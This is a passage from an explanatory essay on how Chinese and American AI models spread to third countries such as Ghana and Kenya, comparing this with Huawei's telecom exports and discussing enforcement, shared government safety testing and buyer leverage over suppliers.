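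But most of these countries' governments already wanted surveillance. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter studied Huawei projects that China had financed abroad. They found that digital repression increased after such projects in autocracies, but found no such effect in democracies, where courts, journalists and opposition parties can object. This suggests that the equipment helps governments carry out repression they already wanted. Western companies have also supplied such governments. Belarus used equipment from Sandvine, a company based in Canada, to block websites during the protests of August 2020. Sandvine cancelled the contract only after journalists reported this.

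A country's choice of equipment suppliers doesn't closely determine its laws either. Kenya has bought a great deal from Huawei, including surveillance cameras for Nairobi, and European companies supply little of the technology that Kenyans use. Yet Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 borrows heavily from the EU's privacy law.

AI could bring less foreign influence than telecom equipment in some ways and more in others. Huawei's engineers installed and maintained the networks, so officials had someone to ask for help. A downloaded Qwen model comes without engineers, and Alibaba has no say in its use. But a model, unlike a network, may give millions of people slanted answers without anyone in the government asking for them. Political scientists have not yet had time to measure whether this changes what people believe.

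How a model is supplied probably matters more than which country it comes from. A closed American model comes with its developer's norms, because a user in Accra has to accept OpenAI's terms and OpenAI can enforce them. Chinese open-weight models come with default answers, but a local company can change these by retraining the model. The nearest Chinese equivalent of the Huawei case would be a complete package such as the one Zhipu sells to foreign governments, with its own hardware on site and, presumably, its own staff to maintain it.

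### Enforcement and shared tests

Some evidence so far suggests that mixed adoption makes rules harder to enforce. When something fails, each of the hospital's suppliers can blame another. If one country bans a model, its users can adapt a different one within days or keep using the old one under a new name. Regulators in smaller countries have to understand models from two rival technology industries, often with only a few staff. Neither superpower is keen to share what it knows about its own models' weaknesses.

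Two separate stacks would not necessarily be easier to police, though. If a Ghanaian hospital had to buy everything from China, one supplier would be responsible for faults, and Beijing could order it to fix them. But Ghana's own regulators would have less influence than they have now, because the hospital could not switch to another country's suppliers. The hardest problem would also remain, because much of the difficulty that seems to come from mixing the stacks comes from open weights. People in both blocs would still run, adapt and misuse the weights that Chinese and American companies had already published.

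Mixed adoption also gives governments a reason to test foreign models. Many American companies now use Chinese models, so CAISI's reports protect American customers as well as serve American trade policy. Japan, whose companies build on Qwen, tested GLM-5.3 itself. If the stacks were separate, neither the United States nor China would have much need for such tests, and each would know less about the other's models.

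Governments already do some of this testing together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In 2025 they compared the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, which matters to a hospital with Twi-speaking patients. NIST lists a set of key practices from the network. China is not a member, but Kenya has also signed up to China's WAICO, so it could pass test methods between the two groups if both allowed it.

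The case for shared tests is strongest for cyberattacks and biological weapons, on which Chinese, European and American officials already agree, and much weaker for political content. Even a good shared test does not by itself bind developers. Moonshot and Z.ai let outsiders test their models before releasing the weights, but nobody abroad could have blocked the release.

Third countries have influence as buyers. Ghana's health ministry could refuse to pay for any medical AI system, whichever country its base model came from, unless the supplier published test results for the adapted version in the languages that patients speak. The software company in Accra would have to comply or lose its main customers, and it would start to prefer base models whose developers had also published such results. This rule would not require agreement between Washington and Beijing, but it would not stop an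 attacker who downloads the same weights.
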